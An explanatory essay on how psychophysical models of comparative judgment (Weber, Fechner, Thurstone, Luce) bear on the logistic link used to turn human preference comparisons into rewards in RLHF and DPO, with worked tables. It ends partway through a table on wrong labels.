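# What psychophysics teaches about modeling human preference comparisons

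## What does a preference comparison tell a reward model?

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. A training program uses many of these choices to work out a score for each answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Turning choices into scores requires a rule that relates how much better one answer is to how often people pick it. Researchers call this rule a link function, or link, and in AI it is usually the logistic curve. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people judge weights, tones, lights and other stimuli, have studied such curves since the nineteenth century. Their findings bear on whether the logistic curve fits the way people compare chatbot answers.

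The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT and lists it as one of three kinds of training that now follow a model's initial training on internet text. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Comparisons are most useful where no answer is simply correct, as with tone or clarity. In many current datasets the judge is a language model, but developers generally turn its choices into scores with the same link.

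### From one choice to a fitted reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow one real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator (the person who compares two answers and reports which is better) preferred GPT-4's answer.

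The training program receives only that choice. The record does not show whether GPT-4's answer was slightly better or enormously better, or whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the fuller sentence or the polite warning. To infer more, the program needs a model of choice. Suppose each answer has a hidden reward, a single number that sums up everything the annotator cares about. Let r(A) be the reward of GPT-4's answer and r(B) the reward of Flan's. The gap is r(A) − r(B), and the link turns the gap into the probability that the annotator picks A.

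Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, ask little of a link. It must stay between 0 and 1, rise all the way, and equal one half when the gap is zero. Many curves qualify, among them the normal curve in the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. The standard choice in AI is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, whose link is logistic:

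P(annotator picks A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equivalently, the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength, exp(r), and A's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. The gap between the two rewards is then the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds in favor of the better answer by about 2.7. Economists call this formula the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

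| Gap | Chance of picking the better answer | Odds | Log-loss if the annotator picks the better answer | Log-loss if the annotator picks the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 403 to 1 | 0.002 | 6.002 |

The two columns on the right show how fitting works. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that produces a single score. They then adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average log-loss over all comparisons:

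log-loss = −log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

For the South African pair, an untrained network might give both answers the same score, for a loss of 0.69. Training raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer and lowers the other. Once the gap reaches 3, the loss is 0.05 and the pair has little further influence on training. If the annotator had clicked "Jacob Zuma" by mistake, the loss at the same gap would be 3.05, and training on that label would strongly push the network to close the gap. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the network gave to the answer the annotator did not choose. At a gap of 6, a wrong click therefore produces a gradient about 400 times as large as a right click does.

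On a single comparison, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap grows. Disagreement between annotators gives it one. If 73 of 100 annotators preferred the Ramaphosa answer and 27 the other, the best-fitting gap would be log(73/27), or about 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the fit as adjusting predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data. Inverting the link also gives a gap directly from a win rate. Zhang and Ying's algorithms do this with several judgments of each pair, after trimming win rates close to 0 or 1, because a unanimous vote would give an infinite gap.

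Real datasets rarely contain a hundred judgments of one pair, so the network has to pool what it learns from similar answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, with each ranking yielding between 6 and 36 comparisons. It also reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

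The 73% agreement rate doesn't determine the gap between two answers, because annotators who behave quite differently can produce the same rate. If every pair had the same gap and annotators chose independently under the logistic link, the gap would be about 1.6, and each annotator would pick the better answer 84% of the time. But the rate would be the same if annotators chose at random on the 55% of pairs where the answers were equally good and never erred on the rest, or if they picked the worse answer on one pair in six however obvious the difference. Using the logistic link to interpret the rate means assuming which of these cases holds.

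The percentage has two interpretations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a description of a noisy judge who might choose differently on another occasion. In Zhang and Ying's account, the noise comes from differences between people. Each option has a value that everyone shares and a private part that varies from person to person, and the percentage is the share of the population that prefers that option. One label per pair is not enough to tell these two sources of noise apart.

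### From the reward to a trained policy

The fitted reward model then takes the annotator's place. In this setting, researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, the policy can drift into odd text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore penalize drift from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Under the best possible policy, each answer's probability is the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities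 sum to one.

The policy therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps, not only the order of the answers. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse by about 7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 400. If the link gives the wrong size for a gap, the error changes these odds exponentially.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula for the best policy to express an answer's reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. The reward becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The remaining difference in reward goes into the same logistic curve and log-loss,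 and training adjusts the language model directly. DPO is simpler to run than the two-stage method. Lambert reports that it tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning but that developers still use it widely. DPO still depends on the logistic link, because the language model now serves as the reward model and any errors in the logistic curve affect its probabilities.

### What unit is a reward in?

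Rewards have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that the constant can even differ for each prompt without changing the predictions or the best policy. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't show that a good poem deserves a higher score than a good proof. The InstructGPT developers chose a zero by shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged 0.

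The unit is also a convention, and it depends on the link function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from noisy scores. When the average scores of two answers differ by μ and the noise has scale s, the chance of choosing the better one is σ(μ/s). Doubling both μ and s leaves every prediction the same. The usual formula fixes s at 1, so it measures reward relative to the annotators' inconsistency. In the data, a reward difference of 1 means only that people choose the better answer 73% of the time.

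If one answer has a reward gap of 6 over its rival and another has a gap of 3, no annotator has reported that the first is "twice as much better". The ratio comes from the logistic curve, which assigns 3 to a win rate of 95% and 6 to a win rate of 99.8%. A different link function would assign other numbers to the same win rates, and their ratio would generally not be two. The choice of link function matters because the policy responds to the size of the gap.

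### What the logistic link takes for granted

Five assumptions come with the curve.

- Only the gap matters. Two excellent answers one unit apart and two dreadful answers one unit apart both give 73%. So do a pair of one-line replies and a pair of long essays.
- The curve is steepest at zero. There, each unit of gap adds choices at a rate of 25 percentage points, against about 20 at a gap of 1 and less than 5 at a gap of 3. Even a gap of 0.1 moves the choice rate, from 50% to 52.5%. No difference is too small to count.
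- Errors vanish at large gaps. The annotator picks the worse answer about once in 21 comparisons at a gap of 3, once in 400 at a gap of 6 and once in 22,000 at a gap of 10.
- There are no ties. The chances of the two answers add up to one, which leaves nothing for "about the same".
- One curve serves all annotators and all prompts.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a shorter list of assumptions for the Bradley-Terry model and adds that they often fail in practice. Two of them, that preferences never form cycles and that a single number can represent them, are about the reward. Changing the link function, which converts reward differences into choice probabilities, would therefore not remove either assumption.

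The assumption about ties depends partly on how developers collect the data. Lambert's *Lecture 8* compares several annotation screens. An early version of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, had a button for a tie. The eight-point scale behind early versions of Anthropic's Claude had no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. Some of these screens also record how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Lambert observes that almost everyone then reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss, so an annotator who slightly preferred A counts the same as one who strongly preferred it.

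Using a single curve for all annotators ignores differences in their expertise, attention and values, which Liu and colleagues point out can bias the rewards. A common fix is to multiply the gap by a reliability figure for each person. Take two annotators with reliabilities of 2 and 0.5. At a gap of 1, they pick the better answer 88% and 62% of the time, which averages to 75%, close to the standard curve. At a gap of 6, the pair still errs on 2.4% of comparisons, about ten times the rate in the table. Their combined choices don't follow a logistic curve, even though each annotator's choices follow one exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that a score fitted to many people's comparisons is not a neutral "human preference", because it depends on the sampling, the choice model and the loss.

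How much these assumptions matter depends on how annotators choose when the gap between two responses is very small or very large. In the same lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. When the gap is this small, choices are close to a coin flip. The logistic curve is steep at its center, which implies that people begin to favor the better poem as soon as there is any difference, but there may be a range in which they can only guess. The South African question is an example of a large gap, because one answer is right and the other is wrong. Annotators' mistakes on such questions may shrink toward zero as the gap widens, or some share of wrong choices may remain however large it gets.

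## How did psychophysics turn errors of judgment into a scale?

Very small and very large gaps are easier to study when an experimenter can measure them, as with weights on a balance. In the 1830s and 1840s, the physiologist Ernst Weber asked people to compare pairs of weights by hand. The smallest difference a person could detect, called the just-noticeable difference (JND), grew with the weights. Maes (2020), in *Statistical mechanical foundation of Weber-Fechner laws*, gives the example of someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 108 and needs a difference of about 80 grams near 1 kilogram. Under Weber's law, the JND is a constant fraction of the stimulus, which is 8% in this example.

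The law is approximate. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that animals' judgments roughly followed it on average but varied widely. In a few studies, the animals even found larger magnitudes easier to tell apart.

A person who lifts the same two weights many times will sometimes call the heavier one lighter. These errors gradually become rarer as the difference between the weights grows, so there is no sharp threshold at which a difference becomes noticeable. Psychologists call the curve of response rates against the size of the difference a psychometric function. Thurstone, in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, wrote that "no one has yet found a just noticeable difference" and defined the JND by convention as the difference that people judge correctly 75% of the time. On a normal curve, setting the JND at 90% correct instead would make it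 1.9 times as large. Appalachian State University's *October 22, 1850* puts Weber's fraction for small weights at 4%, half the figure in Maes's example, and a different convention would be enough to explain the discrepancy.

### Fechner's sum

Weber had a way to put sensations in order. As *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (2024) explains, the physicist Gustav Fechner wanted to quantify them, and for that he needed a unit. In the usual account of his *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), the JND supplies it. Start at 100 grams and go up in steps of 8%. Nine steps lead to 200 grams and nine more to 400. If every step adds the same amount of felt heaviness, each doubling of the weight adds the same amount too, so felt heaviness grows with the logarithm of the weight:

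S = K log(R / R₀)

Here S is the sensation, R the stimulus, R₀ the weakest stimulus a person can detect and K a constant.

*The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) describes how Fechner also used errors directly, by fitting a normal curve to the proportion of trials on which people judged one weight heavier than another. The steeper the curve, the more sensitive the person is at that weight. The method requires the experimenter to know the weights in grams, and a poem or an essay has no equivalent measurement.

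### Thurstone's two impressions

Thurstone's model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) builds the scale from the errors alone. It starts from the observation that a person who judges the same pair of handwriting specimens on several occasions gives different answers. The impression each specimen makes must therefore vary, and in the model it scatters around a usual value, S, with a standard deviation σ, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. The judge picks the specimen that makes the larger impression.

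The choice probability follows in a few steps. Suppose the two impressions are normal, with means S₁ and S₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation r. The judge picks the first specimen whenever the first impression minus the second is above zero. That difference is also normal. Its mean is S₁ − S₂ and its variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂. The chance that it exceeds zero is therefore

P(1 over 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

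where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Thurstone used the formula in reverse. A table of the normal curve converts the observed proportion into z, and z times the square root gives the distance between the two specimens.

The correlation matters because both impressions come from the same judge at the same moment. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which makes r positive, and the shared error cancels in the comparison. Contrast can make r negative, because a fine specimen can make its neighbor look worse. If the gap and both standard deviations are 1, the judge picks the better specimen 76% of the time when r is zero, 84% when r is 0.5 and 72% when r is −0.5.

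If every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions. Thurstone therefore listed five cases, most of which add a simplifying assumption.

| Case | Whose judgments | Spread of impressions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One judge, many repetitions | Differs between items | One value for all pairs |
| II | Many judges, one judgment each per pair | Differs between items | One value for all pairs |
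| III | Either | Differs between items | Zero |
| IV | Either | Differs slightly between items | Zero |
| V | Either | The same for all items | Zero |

In Case V the square root is a constant, σ√2, so the choice probability depends only on the gap. We can still choose the unit. If σ is 1, a gap of 1 is one standard deviation of a single impression and gives the 76% above. If σ√2 is 1, the formula becomes the normal, or probit, link, P = Φ(gap), and a gap of 1 gives 84%. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that nobody should assume equal spreads without an experimental test.

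For a single judge, he spaced the items so that the impressions of one item would form a normal curve, so he did not regard the normal shape as an assumption. He then checked whether the same spacing also gave normal curves for the other items. If it didn't, another shape might work better.

### Why errors carry the distances

Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, uses crimes to show how the size of the minority vote indicates the distance between two items on a scale. If 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55% call B worse than C, then A and B must lie further apart in seriousness than B and C do.

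The choices of a judge who never errs show the order of the items but not how far apart they are. If such a judge always puts A over B and B over C, then values of 3, 2 and 1 fit the choices, and so do 300, 2 and 1. Thurstone's formula and the logistic link both give an infinite gap between two items when one is always chosen over the other. Thurstone points out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that Weber's law could not exist for a person who discriminated perfectly, because it describes how often people confuse stimuli.

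Near-unanimous choices have a milder form of the same problem. With 100 judgments of a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.13 for a 55–45 split and about 0.37 for a 99–1 split, in units of the standard deviation of the difference. Trynes (1993) asked 78 New Zealanders to compare ten crimes, ranging from murder to possession and use of cannabis. So many proportions lay at the boundary that Trynes had to use a version of Case V designed for incomplete data.

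Intermediate items make it possible to measure the distance between two items that people never confuse. Nobody confuses 100 grams with 200, but people do confuse neighboring weights within that range, and the small distances between neighbors add up to the full distance. A reward model can learn the distance between two answers of very different quality in the same way if its training data contain answers of intermediate quality.

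In related AI research, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies how to infer a person's preferences from yes-or-no decisions, such as an emergency doctor's decisions about whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor treats whenever the probability of a heart attack reaches some threshold, which depends on how bad it is to treat a healthy patient compared with missing a sick one. An observer who knows the probabilities tries to infer the threshold, and learns most from cases near it. If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, the paper's theorem implies that 74 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times as rare, the observer needs about 740. When every diagnosis is certain, no algorithm can reliably find the threshold from any number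 of decisions, because doctors with very different priorities all act alike.

This theorem closely resembles Thurstone's method, but here the doctor applies the threshold without error, and the uncertainty lies in the medical evidence. The observer learns how serious one mistake is relative to the other, whereas Thurstone's method measures the distance between two items. In both settings, easy decisions reveal little about the size of the quantity being measured.

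### From a table of choices to scale values

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to the same prompt. Each cell shows how often they preferred the answer in the row to the answer in the column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 69% | 85% |
| B | 31% | – | 76% |
| C | 15% | 24% | – |

The first step converts each proportion into its z value and enters zero for each answer paired with itself. The second averages each row. The third shifts these averages so that the lowest is zero.

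| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row mean | Scale value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 1.09 |
| B | −0.50 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| C | −1.04 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |

The averaging matters because the table contains two estimates of the distance from C to A. The direct comparison gives 1.04, while adding the distances from C to B and from B to A gives about 1.20. The averaging combines them into a single estimate of 1.09. These values are in standard deviations of the difference between two impressions, and multiplying them by 1.41 converts them to standard deviations of a single impression.

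The scale predicts that 67% will prefer A to B, 74% B to C and 86% A to C. The observed figures were 69%, 76% and 85%. These differences are small, since with 100 judgments per pair, chance alone often moves a percentage by four or five points. A single scale therefore fits these choices well, although estimating two gaps from three proportions leaves only one independent check on the fit.

Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 pairs of 19 offenses and told them to underline the more serious one in each pair, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". Vagrancy came out lowest and served as zero. He first computed scale values as if all the spreads were equal, and then estimated a separate spread for each offense. Seduction had a value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, and forgery had a value of 1.562 and a spread of 0.613. The gap of 0.711, divided by the combined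 spread of 0.753, gives a z of 0.94. The formula predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse, and 82% did. Some other predictions missed by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. In one pair, 56% of students rated homicide as more serious than rape, but comparisons with the other offenses placed rape higher. Thurstone thought unreliable data might explain the reversal.

### Sensitivity and criterion

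Thurstone's judge sees two items and picks one. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, also covers judgments of a single item. A listener might hear a burst of noise and have to say whether it contained a faint tone. Noise alone produces impressions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A tone raises the mean to d′ ("d prime"), which measures the listener's sensitivity. The listener says yes when the impression exceeds a cutoff called the criterion.

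Two listeners can be equally sensitive to a tone but differ in how readily they say yes. If the first says yes on 84% of trials with a tone and 50% of those without one, and the second says yes on 50% and 16%, subtracting the z value of the false-alarm rate from the z value of the detection rate gives a d′ of 1 for both. The first listener has more correct detections and more false alarms only because their criterion is lower, at 0 rather than 1. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor also applies a criterion, a threshold on probability.

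In a forced choice, the listener hears two bursts and must say which one contained the tone. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

This is Case V with σ set to 1. A d′ of 1 gives 76% correct, and a JND set at 75% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. In the one-burst task, the same d′ gives at most 69% correct when tone and noise trials are equally common. Percentages from different tasks are therefore hard to compare, which is one reason psychologists report d′.

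In a forced choice, the listener no longer has to decide how strong an impression must be to say yes, but may still favor one position. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equal options 60% of the time. At a d′ of 1, this judge picks the better option 83% of the time when it comes first and 67% when it comes second. The average is 75%, slightly below the unbiased 76%. Averaging the z values of the two percentages instead recovers the correct d′. A "no difference" button would add another criterion for how large a difference must seem before the judge reports one.

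### Are equally noticeable differences equally large?

Fechner's sum depends on every JND adding the same amount of sensation. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows that equally noticeable differences are equal in sensation only if impressions of each stimulus vary by the same amount. For example, three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, might be progressively harder to judge, so that impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. If B is above A by one standard deviation of A, and C is above B by one standard deviation of B, judges will notice both differences 71% of the time, even though the second difference is 1.5 times as large as the first.

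Other critics attacked Fechner's mathematics. The physicist Elsas argued in 1886, and R. Duncan Luce and Ward Edwards again in 1958, that Fechner had treated the JND, a step of definite size, as if it were infinitely small. As a result, his formula makes each JND slightly smaller than he assumed, 96% of the assumed size when the Weber fraction is 8%. Dzhafarov and Colonius reply that Fechner derived the logarithmic law in two ways without using JNDs, each time from the premise that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. He used JND counting as an approximation, which improves as the steps shrink. With a Weber fraction of 1%, the discrepancy is only half a percent, and experimenters can make the steps as small as they like by defining the JND at a success rate closer to 50%.

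This reply answers the charge of bad mathematics, but it doesn't show that the premise about ratios is true. Luce and Edwards also proposed a different task, finding a scale on which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two values. That is the first assumption behind the logistic link. Dzhafarov and Colonius note that no such scale exists for some sets of choices. They take Fechner's lasting idea to be a more general method. The experimenter measures how steeply the psychometric function rises at 50% for each point along the range of stimuli, and adds up these local sensitivities to get the distance between two stimuli. This distance exists even when no single curve can convert it back into choice probabilities.

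The psychologist S. S. Stevens rejected this approach. He used magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers directly to their sensations. According to Stevens, equal ratios of stimuli produce equal ratios of sensations, so sensation is proportional to a power of stimulus intensity. For brightness the exponent is often about one third, so a light must be about eight times as intense to look twice as bright. If Weber's law also holds, a JND is twice as large a step in sensation for a light that looks twice as bright. Studies of loudness also supported Stevens's side. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* (2020) describes how researchers added up the JNDs for two different sounds and could not predict from the totals how loud each one seemed.

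Direct estimates also have problems. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* (2021) argues that Stevens's procedure is biased, and the exponents vary with the range of stimuli and the details of the method. Interpretations of Weber's law also differ. Fechner took it as a law of perception, but according to *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025), Wilhelm Wundt took it as a law of how people compare sensations.

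The dispute persists because errors depend on both the distance between impressions and the noise in them. If felt heaviness is proportional to weight and the noise grows in the same proportion, people will confuse 1,000 grams with 1,080 exactly as often as 100 with 108. Weber's law also holds if felt heaviness follows the logarithm of weight and the noise is constant. But the felt difference between 1,000 and 1,080 grams is ten times that between 100 and 108 on the first account, and equal to it on the second. Choice proportions alone cannot distinguish the two accounts.

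Other kinds of data can also fail to determine the scale. In *What Fechner could not do*, Vincent, Maertens and Aguilar (2024) proved that when people adjust one patch of light until it looks like another, infinitely many pairs of scales would produce the same matches. Researchers are still working on how to separate the scale from the noise, as the title of *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* indicates.

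Case V assumes that noise is constant. This assumption does no harm if the only goal is to predict choices and the predictions are accurate. For a policy, however, the size of the gap between two answers also matters. A gap estimated from choices reflects how rarely people confuse the two answers, and it measures how much better one is only if the noise is the same throughout the scale.

### Judgments with no physical stimulus

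Weber's law relates physical stimuli to confusions, and Fechner's relates physical stimuli to sensations. Thurstone observed that his own law relates sensations to confusions and doesn't involve the physical stimulus, so it applies to handwriting, opinions and crimes as readily as to weights. The formula, the averaging procedure and the check on predicted proportions stay the same. So does the principle that when everyone chooses the same item from a pair, we can't tell how far apart the two items are.

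A balance can show which of two weights is heavier, but nothing comparable shows which of two poems is better, so choices between poems can't be scored as correct or incorrect. The proportions in Thurstone's law measure only how often judges made the same choice. For poems, a just noticeable difference (JND) is the gap in value at which 75% of choices go to the higher-valued poem, and those values are estimated from the choices themselves.

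For the same reason, the shape of the curve is harder to find. In a weight experiment, the experimenter knows that the difference is 4 grams and can plot people's choices against it. Errors on an obvious difference then stand out as lapses, such as the memory lapse or sneeze mentioned in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* (Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang, 2020). With poems, the researcher has to assume a curve to estimate the gap between them. Thurstone called scaling the more difficult problem in theory, because both the values and the precision of the judgments are unknown. The main safeguard is to check that the judgments are internally consistent, which requires many overlapping comparisons of the same items.

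Pooling people creates another difficulty because the law was meant for one judge who compares the same pair repeatedly, whereas Thurstone's students judged each pair once. He called the step from one judge to 266 "a weak point in the argument". In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone considered the step safe if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The normal link converts this split to a gap of 0.25, which looks like near indifference even though every annotator has a firm preference.

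Equal spreads are also harder to justify. Experimenters who study lifted weights use cylinders that look alike, and careful ones keep them at the same temperature so that warmth gives no clue. Thurstone thought this probably made the assumption of equal spreads safe for weights, but he doubted that it held for English compositions, which are much more like chatbot answers than weights are.

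## Does it matter whether the link is logistic or normal?

Thurstone's simplest case leads to a normal link, but nearly all reward models use a logistic one. The choice makes almost no difference for answers of similar quality, because the two curves are nearly the same there. The curves differ more when one answer is much better than the other, and a wrong label on such a pair influences training more under the normal link.

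### Luce's choice axiom

Thurstone started from impressions in the judge's mind, while the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in a 1959 monograph, started from the choices themselves. Under Luce's choice axiom, the ratio of the probabilities of picking two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a person offered coffee, tea and milk picks coffee 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. Coffee is three times as likely as tea, so if the milk runs out, the person should pick coffee 75% of the time and tea 25%.

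Luce proved that choices obey the axiom exactly when each option has a positive strength v such that

P(picking i from a set) = vᵢ / (sum of v over all options in the set)

Machine-learning researchers call this formula softmax. With two options and r = log v, it is the Bradley-Terry model, so the logistic link is Luce's axiom applied to pairs.

Luce's axiom and Thurstone's Case V combine comparisons differently. Suppose people prefer A to B, and B to C, each 75% of the time. Under Luce's axiom the odds multiply, so A beats C at 9 to 1, or 90%. In Case V the z values add, and 0.674 plus 0.674 is 1.348, which corresponds to 91.1%. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Luce printed a table of such predictions to show how close the two theories are.

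### What Yellott proved

The near match raised the question of which noise in Thurstone's impressions would reproduce Luce's axiom exactly. For pairs, Adams and Messick had shown in 1957 that the difference between two impressions must follow a logistic curve. Holman and Marley then found a distribution for the impressions themselves that works for sets of any size. It is the double exponential, also known as the Gumbel distribution:

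P(noise ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

This distribution is lopsided. An option sometimes makes a far better impression than usual but rarely a far worse one. Subtracting one such impression from another cancels the lopsidedness and leaves the symmetric logistic curve.

Their proof amounts to a race between alarm clocks. Each option has an alarm whose chance of ringing in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been silent, and the option whose alarm rings first wins. If the alarms ring at rates v₁, v₂ and so on, option i wins with probability vᵢ divided by the sum of the rates, which is Luce's formula. Taking the negative logarithm of each waiting time turns the earliest alarm into the largest impression, and these impressions have double-exponential noise.

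Nobody had shown that the double exponential was the only noise distribution that reproduces the axiom. Yellott settled the question for models in which impressions are independent and have the same distribution apart from a shift in their usual values. If people only compare pairs, other distributions also reproduce the axiom. The mathematician R. G. Laha had constructed one in 1964, though its formula fills a page and it isn't a plausible theory of choice. If people choose from every pair and also from all three options together, only the double exponential agrees with the axiom. The same holds for experiments with more than three options. By contrast, no distribution in this class except the normal can match all of Case V's predictions, even for pairs.

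Most preference data consist of pairs, so using a logistic link doesn't commit a developer to assuming that impressions follow a double-exponential distribution, and a good fit would not be evidence that they do. Independence also matters, because we can't infer from choices the distribution of an error that all the impressions share.

Yellott also derived the double exponential from a weaker premise than Luce's. If someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. Only double-exponential noise guarantees this for any number of servings within Thurstone's scheme. With normal noise, if coffee beats tea 75% of the time with one cup of each, it wins about 88% of the time with ten, because the best of ten impressions varies less than a single impression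 does.

Luce's axiom has awkward consequences of its own. If the three drinks are equally attractive and only the coffee comes in two cups, coffee's share rises from a third to a half, although no new drink has been added. Luce also proved that if a judge picks the best of three options by taking the largest impression and the worst by taking the smallest, the axiom cannot hold for both tasks unless all the options are equally good. Yellott's theorem explains why, because reversing the scale also reverses the lopsided noise.

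A logistic link can fit data that Luce's choice model does not, so evidence against Luce's axiom is not necessarily evidence against the link. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978), two students sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness. Their judgments fitted a Thurstone model with logistic noise but departed substantially from Luce's model, especially when payoffs favored some responses. The study had only two listeners, and they sorted sounds rather than comparing pairs. Researchers still use both Luce's and Thurstone's theories, and according to *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory*, their choice seems to depend more on the habits of their field than on theory or data.

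### The two curves on one scale

A fair comparison needs a common unit. If both curves pass through 75% at a gap of one JND, then at a gap of g JNDs

logistic: P = 3^g / (1 + 3^g)

normal: P = Φ(0.674g)

| Gap in JNDs | Better answer chosen, logistic | Better answer chosen, normal | Logistic error rate divided by normal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 1.0 |
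| 2 | 90.0% | 91.1% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 99.86% | 99.997% | 53 |

The logistic and normal curves never differ by more than about 1.5 percentage points, and they differ most at a gap of about 2.7 JNDs. A hundred judgments of a pair are too few to detect that difference. Zhang and Ying remark that both models are often the most accurate ones when the options are close in value, which is also where the two models are hardest to tell apart.

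Paired choices can also fail to distinguish a third curve from the logistic and the normal. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model of animal choice that, for pairs, amounts to a Thurstone model with exponential noise. Yellott notes that this model, Luce's and Case V all fit Dawkins's large collection of paired choices very well. On the scale above, Dawkins's curve gives 87.5% at 2 JNDs and 96.9% at 4, where its error rate is about nine times that of the normal curve.

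The two links differ in how fast errors become rare as the separation grows. Each extra JND divides the odds of an error by three under the logistic link, and by an increasing factor under the normal link. At 6 JNDs, the logistic link implies one error in 730 judgments and the normal link about one in 38,500.

The choice of link affects the reward gap inferred from a given share of votes. If 99% of annotators choose the better answer, the gap is 4.2 JNDs under the logistic link and 3.4 under the normal. At 99.9%, the gaps are 6.3 and 4.6 JNDs. The same votes therefore give a wider spread of rewards under the logistic link, but only for pairs on which people almost always agree.

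### What one wrong label does

These small differences in probability become larger differences in loss when an annotator mistakenly clicks the answer that the reward model scores lower. The table shows the loss on that label and the label's pull, which is how much the loss would fall for each JND that training moved the gap toward the label.

| Gap against the label, in JNDs | Logistic loss | Normal loss | Logistic pull | Normal pull |
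|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.42 | 0.99 | 1.22 |
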